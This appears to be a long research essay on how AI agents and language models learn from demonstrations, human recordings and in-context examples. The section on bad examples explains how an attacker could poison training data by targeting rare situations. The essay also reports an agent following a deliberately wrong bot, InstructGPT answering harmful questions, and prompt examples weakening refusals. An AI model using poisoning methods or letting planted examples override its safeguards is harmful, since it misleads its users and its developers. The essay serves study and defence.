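Children sometimes copy actions that don't help, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a typical experiment, an adult gets a toy out of a box but includes an unnecessary step, such as tapping the lid with a stick, and many children tap the lid too. An agent trained like the sphere agent would have no incentive to keep tapping, because it delays the reward. A KL penalty towards recorded human behaviour could preserve the tapping, but only if the delay reduced the agent's return very little.

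Children over-imitate more in difficult tasks, according to the review *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans*. They are also more likely to copy an adult than another child when a task is new, but more likely to copy another child when it is familiar. The first two findings fit the idea that learners copy when they lack information. The preference for other children in familiar tasks is harder to explain this way, and may have more to do with fitting in. The review discusses over-imitation as possible evidence that imitation evolved to pass on social norms. A trained agent would need an extra reward for conformity to develop a similar motive.

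Selective trust is a better model for a reward-trained agent. In the usual experiment, a child hears two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. When the two then give different names for an unfamiliar object, the child tends to believe the person who was right before. An agent could learn to do this if it trained with both reliable and unreliable demonstrators and could observe how well each had performed. But MEDAL-ADR's experts were nearly always right, so its training did not reward comparing them.

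People may also copy those who have prestige. In a study by Chudek and colleagues that the review cites, children saw two adults and tended to copy the one bystanders were paying attention to. This can be a useful shortcut when a child can't judge the adults' skill directly.

The changing colours of the agents in Goal Cycle were meant as prestige cues. Each agent's colour depended on a value cₜ. After a reward of zero or more, the program updated the value by

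cₜ = α · cₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

where rₜ is the latest reward and α makes older rewards count for less. After a penalty, the value went back to zero. This is closer to what *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning* calls a payoff-based rule, in which copying depends on how well the demonstrator has done recently. The difference matters for an agent that has surpassed people. If it has learned to follow whoever is earning the most, it will ignore a person who earns less than it does, even if that person knows what is wanted.

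Reward alone may be enough to teach an agent these kinds of selectivity. Researchers have described at least 26 strategies that people use to learn from others, such as copying the majority or successful people. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that a single general process of learning from reward can explain key parts of this collection. If so, an agent could learn to trust accurate or prestigious people where this led to reward in training, and to stop trusting them when it no longer did.

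Human behaviour is only a rough guide to what a reward-trained agent would do. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found that people copy less than would maximise their payoff. Reward-trained agents might therefore copy more than people do when copying increases their reward, and give it up more completely when it doesn't.

Animals also copy others when their own information is inadequate, hard to obtain or out of date, according to studies listed in Kendal's lecture on animal cultures, *Social Learning Strategies*. But an animal can learn from others without copying what they do. Cleaner fish feed on the surfaces of larger fish, called clients, which may leave if a cleaner eats the food it prefers. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, young cleaner fish watched adults feed from model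 clients. They learned to eat the food they liked less, which made the interaction last longer, and to choose the clients that gave them more. They were influenced more by what happened to the adults than by what the adults chose.

An agent that has surpassed its demonstrator could still learn from people, for instance by watching someone make a mistake and then avoiding it. The best response to a demonstration can be to do the opposite. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* describes an experiment in which participants saw what several demonstrators chose and received a signal about whether those demonstrators were playing the same game as them. The best strategy was to follow the majority if the game was the same and the minority if it was different. A signal that was always wrong was as useful as one that was always right, as long as the participant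 knew which it was.

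## Tests with wrong, hostile and unrepresentative demonstrators

An agent can learn as much from a demonstrator who is always wrong as from one who is always right, as long as it notices that the demonstrator is wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested whether MEDAL-ADR would notice. They paired the trained agent with an anti-expert, a bot that always went to an incorrect sphere next. The agent followed the bot anyway and kept losing points.

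### Following a bot that is always wrong

The tests used five spheres in worlds 32 metres across, with obstacles, and the bot stayed visible throughout. The researchers tried three kinds of bot in 100 randomly generated tasks each, and they also describe how the agent did by itself on their page of *cultural transmission videos*:

| Partner | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| Expert | About the same as the expert's |
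| Bot moving at random | About the same as random movement |
| None | About the same as with the random bot |
| Anti-expert | Far below random movement |

Moving at random or standing still usually earns 0 or 1 point. An agent that follows the anti-expert gains a point at the first sphere and loses one at every later sphere. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that a bot going round the correct five-sphere circuit in a flat world of the same size averages 23.5 points. As a rough guide to the possible loss, an agent that entered 24 spheres in a consistently wrong order would finish with −22.

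The agent had enough information to avoid this. Its network receives its most recent reward as an input, so it could observe each penalty, and the correct order can be deduced from the penalties. Suppose that order is red, blue, green, yellow, purple, and the anti-expert goes from red to green to purple to blue. The agent gains one point and loses three, but the three penalties leave only one possible circuit. Green can't be next to red or purple, so it lies between blue and yellow. Purple can't be next to green or blue, so it lies between yellow and red. That leaves red and blue as neighbours. A perfect reasoner would be two points down but could score at every sphere for the rest of the episode.

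Shah and colleagues would have accepted a weaker result, in which the agent followed the anti-expert until the first penalty and then started exploring by itself.

### Why the agent learned to follow

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation: a system that does well in training keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend. Rewards in training can only favour one policy over another if the two behave differently on the training tasks. Because the partner was always right in training, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "go where the partner goes" produced the same movements whenever the partner was there, so the reward did not favour the first.

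Hiding the expert for part of the episode, as the designers did in training, does not solve this, because it rewards an agent for remembering the expert's circuit but never for treating it as possibly wrong.

When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and lost few points. It lost more when it followed the anti-expert, because it was skilled enough to keep up round the obstacles. The reward was also correct, whereas VPT's agent was rewarded for phantom items. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, say they did not design the anti-expert example, which came from DeepMind's earlier work on the agent.

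Calling what the agent learned a "goal" may overstate what the experiment shows. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent's behaviour must fit a goal, though the agent need not represent one internally. The agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it could do the task well after a little further training. The experiment did not test this. MEDAL-ADR can't solve the task without a demonstrator, so it may have followed the anti-expert partly because it had no other way to look for the order. However, it could have avoided most of the penalties by standing still. The earlier run on an easy task also suggests that further training could work, since that agent learned to experiment after it had learned to follow.

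MEDAL-ADR probably never learned to experiment because its designers kept the tasks hard enough for copying to remain worthwhile. The agent kept following demonstrators but got no practice in experimenting, which it needs to do when a demonstrator is wrong.

The tests on the 100 tasks also used only one trained agent. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze where an agent could recognise its target by colour or by shape. Changing only the random seed could change which feature the agent pursued. Another run of MEDAL-ADR's training might likewise produce an agent that responds differently to the anti-expert, although the training would give it no more reason to distrust a partner.

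### Clumsy demonstrators and late mistakes

MEDAL-ADR had already been tested with less extreme demonstrators. In one test, a bot with random noise added to its movements was present for 900 steps and absent for the next 900. The agent's score for the whole episode was divided by what a noise-free bot earns in 900 steps, so an agent that followed perfectly but remembered nothing would get 1, and one that also remembered perfectly would get 2. The agent could remember the circuit with up to 30% noise and could still follow the bot with 50%, although no bot in its training had moved noisily. Above 50%, the bot could no longer do the task.

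This shows that the agent tolerates clumsy movement, not that it tolerates false information. A bot that staggers from red to blue still shows the correct order, while the anti-expert moves smoothly but visits the colors in the wrong order.

The designers also show two individual episodes in which the bot's order was wrong. In one, the bot demonstrated a wrong circuit and disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that circuit alone. In the other, the bot followed the correct circuit for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong order. The agent switched too, even though it had spent half the episode earning points on the correct circuit. The agent seems to rely on its memory of a demonstration only when there is no bot to follow.

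The agent follows whoever moved last, whether or not that is the right person to defer to. Someone who demonstrates the wrong order by mistake could therefore probably correct the agent by walking the right order afterwards, but a stranger could overwrite a good demonstration just as easily.

### Training an agent to choose whom to copy

Both teams suggest training an agent with a wider range of demonstrators, including clumsy ones and ones with different aims, but neither did so. Such an agent might learn to judge demonstrators by their results, much as children learn to trust reliable informants.

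In principle, a few misleading demonstrators should be enough, because following a demonstrator also gives the agent the information it needs to check that demonstrator. Suppose that following an expert earns 24 points, following an anti-expert earns −22, and 5% of the demonstrators are anti-experts. An agent that always follows averages 21.7 points, while one that permanently stops following at the first penalty averages 22.8. However, this difference of about 5% might be slow to detect in training because of the normal variation between episodes. If half the demonstrators were anti-experts, the benefit of checking would be obvious, but following would earn a beginner only one point on average, so it might never learn to follow. It may therefore be better to add anti-experts after the agent has learned to follow.

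Shah and colleagues tested the effect of varied training in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, the agent learned to run there and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. Demonstrators can mislead in many ways, for instance by being right until the agent trusts them. An agent trained only with bots that were always right or always wrong might not cope with that.

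Experiments with other agents offer some support. A learner in Borsa and colleagues' maze learned from reward to take the fruit that its teacher was not heading for. Ndousse and colleagues added two randomly moving agents to a test maze with two experts, and their social learner still did better than the comparison agents. But a randomly moving agent is easier to ignore than a bot that walks purposefully to the wrong place.

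Demonstrators also may not tell a learner what their aims are. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) points out that agents may be competitors, have their own goals or belong to different institutions, so a learner can't assume they will share what they know. The learner may have to rely only on their behaviour and its own results.

*Goal Misgeneralization* also suggests keeping several policies that all did well in training and asking a person when the policies disagree. If one policy followed the bot and another followed the reward, the first penalty would reveal the disagreement. However, training would have to produce both policies, and the agent might ask for help too often. It would also need to ask someone other than the person giving the wrong demonstration.

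### When a few people stand for many

Demonstrators who make no mistakes can still cause problems if they are unlike the people the agent will meet. A clone roughly reproduces the proportions in its data. If 90% of the recorded players are bold and 10% are cautious, it will usually act boldly, even if half the people it later plays with are cautious. AlphaStar's replays came from the top 22% of players, which is sensible for an agent that has to win but would be a poor choice for one that has to predict an average partner.

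With live demonstrators, one person's unusual habits affect only the agents that watch that person, and the next person can show something else. The choice of training demonstrators also determines whom the agent can learn from. MEDAL-ADR trained with bots that headed for the next sphere at a limited range of speeds. It could also follow the one person in its test recordings, but someone who often stops or doubles back might be harder for it to follow. An unrepresentative group of training demonstrators could produce an agent that some people can direct more easily than others.

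If several people are present, the agent also has to choose which one to imitate. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023), a study of how people make this choice, notes that imitation learning in robotics typically assumes a single demonstrator. MEDAL-ADR's attention loss trained the agent to track the nearest other player, which in training was the expert, so in a kitchen with two cooks it might follow whoever stood closer.

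### Bad and missing examples in recorded play

A learner can draw the wrong conclusions from recordings even when every example is correct. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, but an assistant that used them would favor expensive night flights. Removing bad examples can't help because there are none. The assistant needs another example, such as a choice between two non-stop flights, one by day and one by night.

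Poisoning is the deliberate addition of harmful examples to training data. The damage depends on where those examples occur. If 1% of the examples in a common situation show a bad action, a clone will take that action about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can correct this if the action reduces reward. With the penalty KL(π ‖ π_human) weighted by β = 0.1, the optimal probability of a bad action that loses one point of reward falls to about one in two million. If the action earns as much as the alternative, its probability stays at 1%.

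An attacker could have more effect by targeting a rare situation. Ten hours of video would be only 0.014% of the 70,000 hours that VPT learned from, but if they contained the only examples of some strange arrangement of blocks, the clone might copy what they showed whenever it encountered that arrangement. Reinforcement learning would not directly correct this unless the arrangement also appeared during that stage of training.

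Filtering can remove some bad examples before training. But a filter like the one VPT used on web videos would not remove footage of a player deliberately doing the wrong thing. AlphaStar fine-tuned its clone on winning games, which excludes many bad strategies but would not exclude a player who won while behaving strangely in one rare situation.

Filtering can also make a sample less representative, as when researchers select skilled players. Researchers could give bold and cautious players equal weight by counting each cautious recording nine times. However, this would exaggerate the quirks of the few cautious players in the data, and it can't represent people who are missing from it.

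It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a failure came from bad examples or from missing ones. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, sometimes gave informative answers to harmful questions. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few such questions, so it learned to be informative without learning when to decline. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred those answers, in which case their ratings trained the model to give them.

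### How far an error spreads

The two routes differ in when an error enters and how long it lasts. The live-demonstrator route has two places where things can go wrong, since the demonstrators in training shape the agent's general tendency to follow:

| Source of error | When it enters | What it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or skewed recordings | Before reinforcement learning | Any episode in which the situation arises | Correct the data and retrain, or penalise the behaviour in further training |
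| A misleading live demonstration | During an episode | The rest of that episode | Clear the agent's memory or, probably, give a correct demonstration |
| Training only with demonstrators who are right | During reinforcement learning | Any later episode with a misleading demonstrator | Train further with mixed demonstrators |

A team can inspect recorded examples before the agent acts on them, but an agent that learns from a live demonstrator may act on a mistake within seconds. However, a poisoned recording can affect every copy of the trained agent, while an anti-expert can spoil only the episodes in which it is present.

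### Misleading examples in a prompt

Examples in a language model's prompt can mislead it much as live demonstrations can mislead an agent. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

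Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" when it had to add 6 and 2. The prompt began by explaining that the computer gives the value once it has all the variables, but every example included a question, and Gopher followed the examples. Like Alice's flights, the examples were all correct but left out the case that would have distinguished between two possible rules. Adding an example with no unknowns would be the obvious remedy, although the researchers don't report trying it.

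False examples can conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a prompt labels admiring film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive". A model that uses the examples only to recognise the task would still label new reviews correctly, while one that learns the labels from them would reverse its answers. Accuracy alone can't show which response is better, since the user may have made a mistake or may want the labels reversed.

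Harmful examples in a prompt can also weaken a model's trained refusals. But unless someone trains the model on the conversation, the examples stop influencing it directly once they are no longer in its context.

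## How language models combine pretraining with demonstrations in the prompt

A language model learns from both recorded human behaviour and live demonstrations. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of mostly human text. This is behavioural cloning with words instead of keypresses. A user can then put examples in the prompt, which the model also imitates, without any change to its weights.

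*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ending with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, gives "Polish" the highest probability. It learned Curie's nationality in pretraining, but without the examples it could have continued with her profession instead.

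Examples in a prompt differ from a live demonstrator in three ways. The sphere agent had to work out which of its own movements would reproduce another figure's path, whereas examples in a prompt are already in the form that the model has to produce. The sphere agent also gained and lost points as it went, which it could have used to check a demonstration, even if it didn't. A language model gets no reward until it has finished answering, and after training it usually gets none at all. Finally, a user picks examples to convey something, while MEDAL-ADR's bots simply did the task.

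Language models also acquire this ability differently. The sphere agent learned to follow through reward, whereas pretraining only trains a model to predict text.

### Examples as evidence

Xie and colleagues explain how prediction alone could produce this ability. They suppose that every document follows a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, and that a model has to infer the concept from the first few lines to predict the rest. Examples in a prompt are evidence of a concept in the same way. The model's prediction is an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt:

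p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt).

After n examples, a wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is its prior weight times exp(n · r), where r is the average log ratio of an example's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one. If r is negative, this weight shrinks exponentially as the user adds examples.

Take a prompt that reverses the labels of film reviews, and suppose that pretraining has made the usual labels 999 times as probable as reversed ones. If 10% of labels are mistakes under either scheme, each reversed example is nine times as probable under the reversed scheme, so it divides the odds by nine:

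| Reversed examples | Odds of usual to reversed labels | Probability of the reversed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 111 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 12.3 to 1 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.15 to 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.017 to 1 | 98% |

Three more examples would be enough to overcome a prior a thousand times stronger. The calculation resembles the Bayesian view of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and adding examples has much the same effect as lowering β, the weight of the penalty. But the examples don't change the model's weights, so the odds return to the original 999 to 1 when the user removes them.

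The proof assumes that the model has learned its pretraining data perfectly and that the concept the examples demonstrate is one of those that generated the pretraining documents. If pretraining gave reversed labels a probability of zero, no number of examples would lead the model to use them. The examples must also carry enough information to make up for their unusual sequence, since a biography would not normally go from Einstein's nationality straight to Gandhi's.

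Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial dataset. Networks trained on it did better with more examples in the prompt and with longer ones, as predicted. Larger networks also learned better from these examples than smaller ones that were equally good at predicting the training text, which the theory doesn't explain.

Language models seem to be only roughly Bayesian. If a Bayesian learner generates further examples from its own predictions and learns from them, its predictions should not drift on average, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models fail this test. A fairly simple formula can still describe their behaviour well. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses one to predict how much probability a model gives to reversed labels for financial news, based on the number of examples and the strength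 of a direct adjustment to the network's internal activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour. Reversing the labels took many more examples than making the model adopt a persona, as we would expect if the usual labels have a strong prior.

### How the ability appears and fades

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied what kind of data produces this ability. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label handwritten characters. The dataset had 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence consisted of eight labelled drawings and a ninth for the network to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels in its weights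 or look for a matching character among the eight.

Two tests distinguished these methods. One used new characters with random labels, which the model could get right only by looking back at earlier examples in the sequence. The other used familiar characters that appeared nowhere else in the sequence, so the model had to recall their labels from training.

Networks learned to look back at earlier parts of the sequence when the data was bursty, meaning the same character often appeared several times in one sequence, and when there were many characters that each appeared rarely. It also helped if a character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each one. Human text has all these properties. An unusual surname may appear many times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, and "bank" means different things in different documents.

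Recurrent networks of a similar size did not learn to look back when trained on this data. MEDAL-ADR's recurrent network did learn from demonstrations, but the order of the spheres in its task changed in every episode, so the network could not succeed by memorising one order.

Most of the transformers either memorised the characters or relied on what came earlier in the sequence. When the characters had a Zipfian distribution, the transformers did both, memorising the common characters and relying on the sequence for rare ones. In this distribution, the second most common character appears half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often, roughly like words in English.

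However, the ability may not last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for up to a hundred times as many steps. Every training sequence contained a match, so a network could get every answer right by using the earlier examples in the sequence. The networks learned to do this, then gradually shifted to relying on memorised labels, while their training loss kept falling.

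Deeper networks also lost the ability. Training on more characters slowed the loss, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the runs lasted, but networks with that penalty memorised little or nothing. Singh and colleagues suspect that memorising and searching for a match compete for space in the network, and that memorising eventually replaces searching because a search is never perfectly precise.

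The sphere agent stopped copying on its easy task when it could score more by itself, whereas these networks stopped looking back at the context even though doing so already gave them the right answers. A developer who watched only the training loss would not notice the change. But the labels never changed during training, so the networks could memorise them. We can't tell from this result whether the ability would fade in a network that needs new information in every episode. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and they suggest that the many rare words in natural language may help the ability last longer.

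### Reversed labels and many examples

When the examples in a prompt agree with what a model learned in pretraining, it is hard to tell whether the model is using the examples or its pretraining. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, separated the two influences by reversing the labels in the examples. They used six tasks with two labels each, such as judging whether a review is positive, and gave each model 32 examples per prompt. They marked answers against the true labels, so a model that followed reversed examples would score below 50%.

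OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a leading model in 2022, scored 90.3% when the examples in the prompt had correct labels and 22.5% when the labels were reversed, so it followed the reversed labels about three-quarters of the time. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers.

Wei and colleagues conclude that models become able to override their pretraining as they get larger. This is surprising on the Bayesian account if larger models have stronger priors, unless they also get more evidence from each example. But size isn't a complete explanation, because the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues count it as small because it behaved like the small models, which makes their conclusion partly circular.

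Later results for small models conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that small models can't reverse their labels from examples alone. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion weights, could learn reversed labels in tasks such as detecting hate speech. However, it measured whether examples improved performance, and a model can improve without reversing most of its answers.

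Models seem to need a change in their weights to learn some reversals. In one task from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly. Training on the swapped answers worked much better, especially when combined with examples in the prompt.

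On less familiar material, examples in the prompt can outweigh what a model already knows. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) had language models predict the properties of short protein fragments, with either reversed-label examples or no examples. The models did worse with the reversed labels in 22 of 25 combinations of model and task, so they were generally using the labels and not just recognising the type of question.

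Newer models can also take far more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy at classifying images of skin lesions was 16 percentage points higher with many examples than with seven. Gemini and GPT-4o each improved by 17% on average compared with having no examples, but that average uses the number of examples that worked best on each dataset, so it probably overstates what a user could expect. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that Gemini's accuracy rose steadily with more examples on tasks that relied on knowledge, but not on some that relied on reasoning.

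### An assistant from three examples

A language model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. When asked a question, it may repeat the question or add more, since text on the internet often continues that way. Developers usually correct this by training the model further, but in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did it with a prompt containing general instructions and three example answers, a method they call URIAL. On their own set of 1,000 questions, models prompted this way matched or beat the trained assistant versions of two strong models.

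"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" argues that further training mostly changes a model's style. It compares each token in an assistant model's answers with the token the original model would have chosen at that point. The two agreed on 77.7% of tokens, and most of the large differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". This measure understates the effect of training. The original model always continued from the assistant's own words, so the comparison doesn't show what answer it would have written on its own. The measure also counts every token equally, although a single different word can turn an answer into a refusal.

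Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks a model's answers to a question and a follow-up out of ten:

| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Trained assistant, first answer | Trained assistant, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
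| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the trained assistant on first answers for only two models, both from Lin and colleagues' original tests. It did much worse on follow-up questions, partly because its examples contained none. Adding follow-ups to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44.

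Much of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had the model always pick its most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored about 6.5, compared with 7.0 for URIAL.

Adding more good examples helped, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30. A search for the best three examples to add raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on first answers to 7.81, still below the 8.27 of its trained version. Matching answers to questions also mattered, as the same model's score dropped to 2.13 when Zhao and colleagues shifted the answers so that each followed the wrong question.

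Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and training directly, using the same examples for both. With high-quality examples, the first answers were about equally good. For follow-ups, training was clearly better, and prompting was worse than giving the model no examples. They think the prompted model imitated the style of the examples too closely.

### Showing an agent how to use a computer

The closest current equivalent of the sphere agent's demonstrator is a recording that a computer-use agent receives before it starts work. These agents operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A demonstration can show details that their instructions often leave out, such as how a particular user names files or which template that user prefers.

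A raw recording is a poor guide for an agent because a click at certain coordinates is useless once the window has moved. In *ShowUI-Aloha*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore use a model to turn a person's recording into a written description of each step, including its purpose and expected result. They report that this let their agent complete more of 361 desktop tasks than existing agents did. Agents can also use recordings made for other people. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a system that searches online tutorials for relevant passages and gives them to an agent while it works, without changing its weights.

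In *Instruction Agent* (2025), hired annotators recorded demonstrations for 20 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. The agent completed 60% of the tasks, compared with 0% for leading agents without demonstrations. The researchers had picked tasks that all those agents failed, so the gap exaggerates the usual benefit.

*UI-Mate* (2026) gives a better comparison, because Tencent's researchers tested the same agent on the same tasks with and without a demonstration:

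| Tasks | Demonstrator | Score without demonstration | Score with demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 long tasks, mostly making computer games | Person | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| 33 office tasks | Stronger AI agent | 67.9 | 81.1 |
| 30 OSWorld tasks | Stronger AI agent | 40.3 | 65.8 |

The agent completed 35.4% of the office tasks in full, up from 17.2%. In one of the game tasks, the agent had to choose which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed one copy of the character instead of the template for all copies, which looks almost the same on screen. The demonstration showed it where to make the change.

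Human recordings produced the smallest gain, but the agent had less room to improve on those tasks and already did three of them perfectly. With the recordings, it did slightly worse on three others. It also received online tutorials, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the demonstrations. The researchers chose OSWorld tasks that UI-Mate had failed and a stronger agent could do, which favoured demonstrations. The demonstration still lowered the score on four of the 30 tasks.

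UI-Mate's training included demonstrations that matched the task, departed from it or were unrelated to it, so that the agent would learn to trust the screen when it disagreed with the demonstration. MEDAL-ADR had no such training. The UI-Mate researchers also found that a whole demonstration could confuse the agent and make it follow later steps too early, so they show it only the current stage in detail. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a finding that one demonstration brings no overall benefit when a language model controls a robot directly, and argues that the robot needs to see the right part of the demonstration at the right time.

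In all three of UI-Mate's comparisons, the demonstration showed the same task the agent had to do. People will more often want to show an agent one task and have it do a similar one. To test this, the researchers recorded people doing 45 related tasks, but they have so far run only a ten-task pilot.

### Testing a model before and after further training

Prompting is a good way to measure steerability because the weights are the same with and without the examples, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the prompt. Examples with reversed labels are especially useful because the number needed to reverse a model's answers indicates how hard its existing behaviour is to override.

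To measure persistence, researchers would have to repeat the same tests as training changes the weights, as Singh and colleagues did with their small networks. Wei and colleagues made a simpler comparison between PaLM, a Google language model, and Flan-PaLM, the same model after supervised training to follow instructions.

When every label was reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. The additional training had made the usual labels harder to override. But Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar" in place of "negative" and "positive". Its smallest version beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 percentage points.

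Flan-PaLM had become better at learning from examples but less likely to follow them when they contradicted its prior. Both tests were needed to see this, because the arbitrary labels alone would suggest that it had become easier to direct, and the reversed labels alone that it had become worse at learning from examples. The trade-off may not be inevitable, since text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions and still followed most reversed labels. Flan-PaLM's extra training was supervised, so the comparison doesn't show what a long period of reinforcement learning would do to either ability.

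## What reinforcement learning does to the human priors of language models

Developers now put language models through long periods of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which makes these models the largest test of whether a prior from recorded human behaviour lasts. In one widely used form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives the model 1 point if its final answer to a mathematics or programming problem is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward does not require the model to reason as a person would.

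Pretraining gives a model abilities, a style of reasoning and something like values, and reinforcement learning may affect each differently. For instance, a model could keep all the algebra it learned but stop writing out its reasoning in sentences people can follow.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

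Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 47.5%, but its pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because the original model had a 92% chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model never solves it.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained a model with about seven billion weights on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and tested it on 821 others:

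| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a separate set of 30 competition problems, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 19. The original model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the original could solve, and solved one that the original could not.

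A model with hundreds of attempts might guess a numerical answer by luck, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems. The original model had reached the right answer to 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics, and it had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so guesswork doesn't explain the result.

However, models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared finished very slightly above the original model's 69.1% on the new problems, even though they say that the original models consistently overtake the trained ones as k grows. The small training set may also explain some of the decline. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had practised each of the 2,000 about 29 times. Between steps 300 and 450, its pass@1 rose by nine points on the training problems but by only one on the new ones, so it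 was probably learning the particular problems in the training set.

The model trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) had a similar pass@1 to the model trained without one, but a much lower pass@128. In theory, such a weak penalty should do little to preserve the prior, but that doesn't explain why it would lower pass@128.

Imitation widened the range of problems a model could solve more than reinforcement learning did. A model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its original version with both small and large numbers of attempts per problem (k). Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher, whereas current reinforcement learning methods mostly select from the reasoning it learned in pretraining.

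*ProRL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning does add abilities if it runs for long enough, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could take a model past its original limits. They trained for 450 steps, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentions thousands of steps for training models to reason at length.

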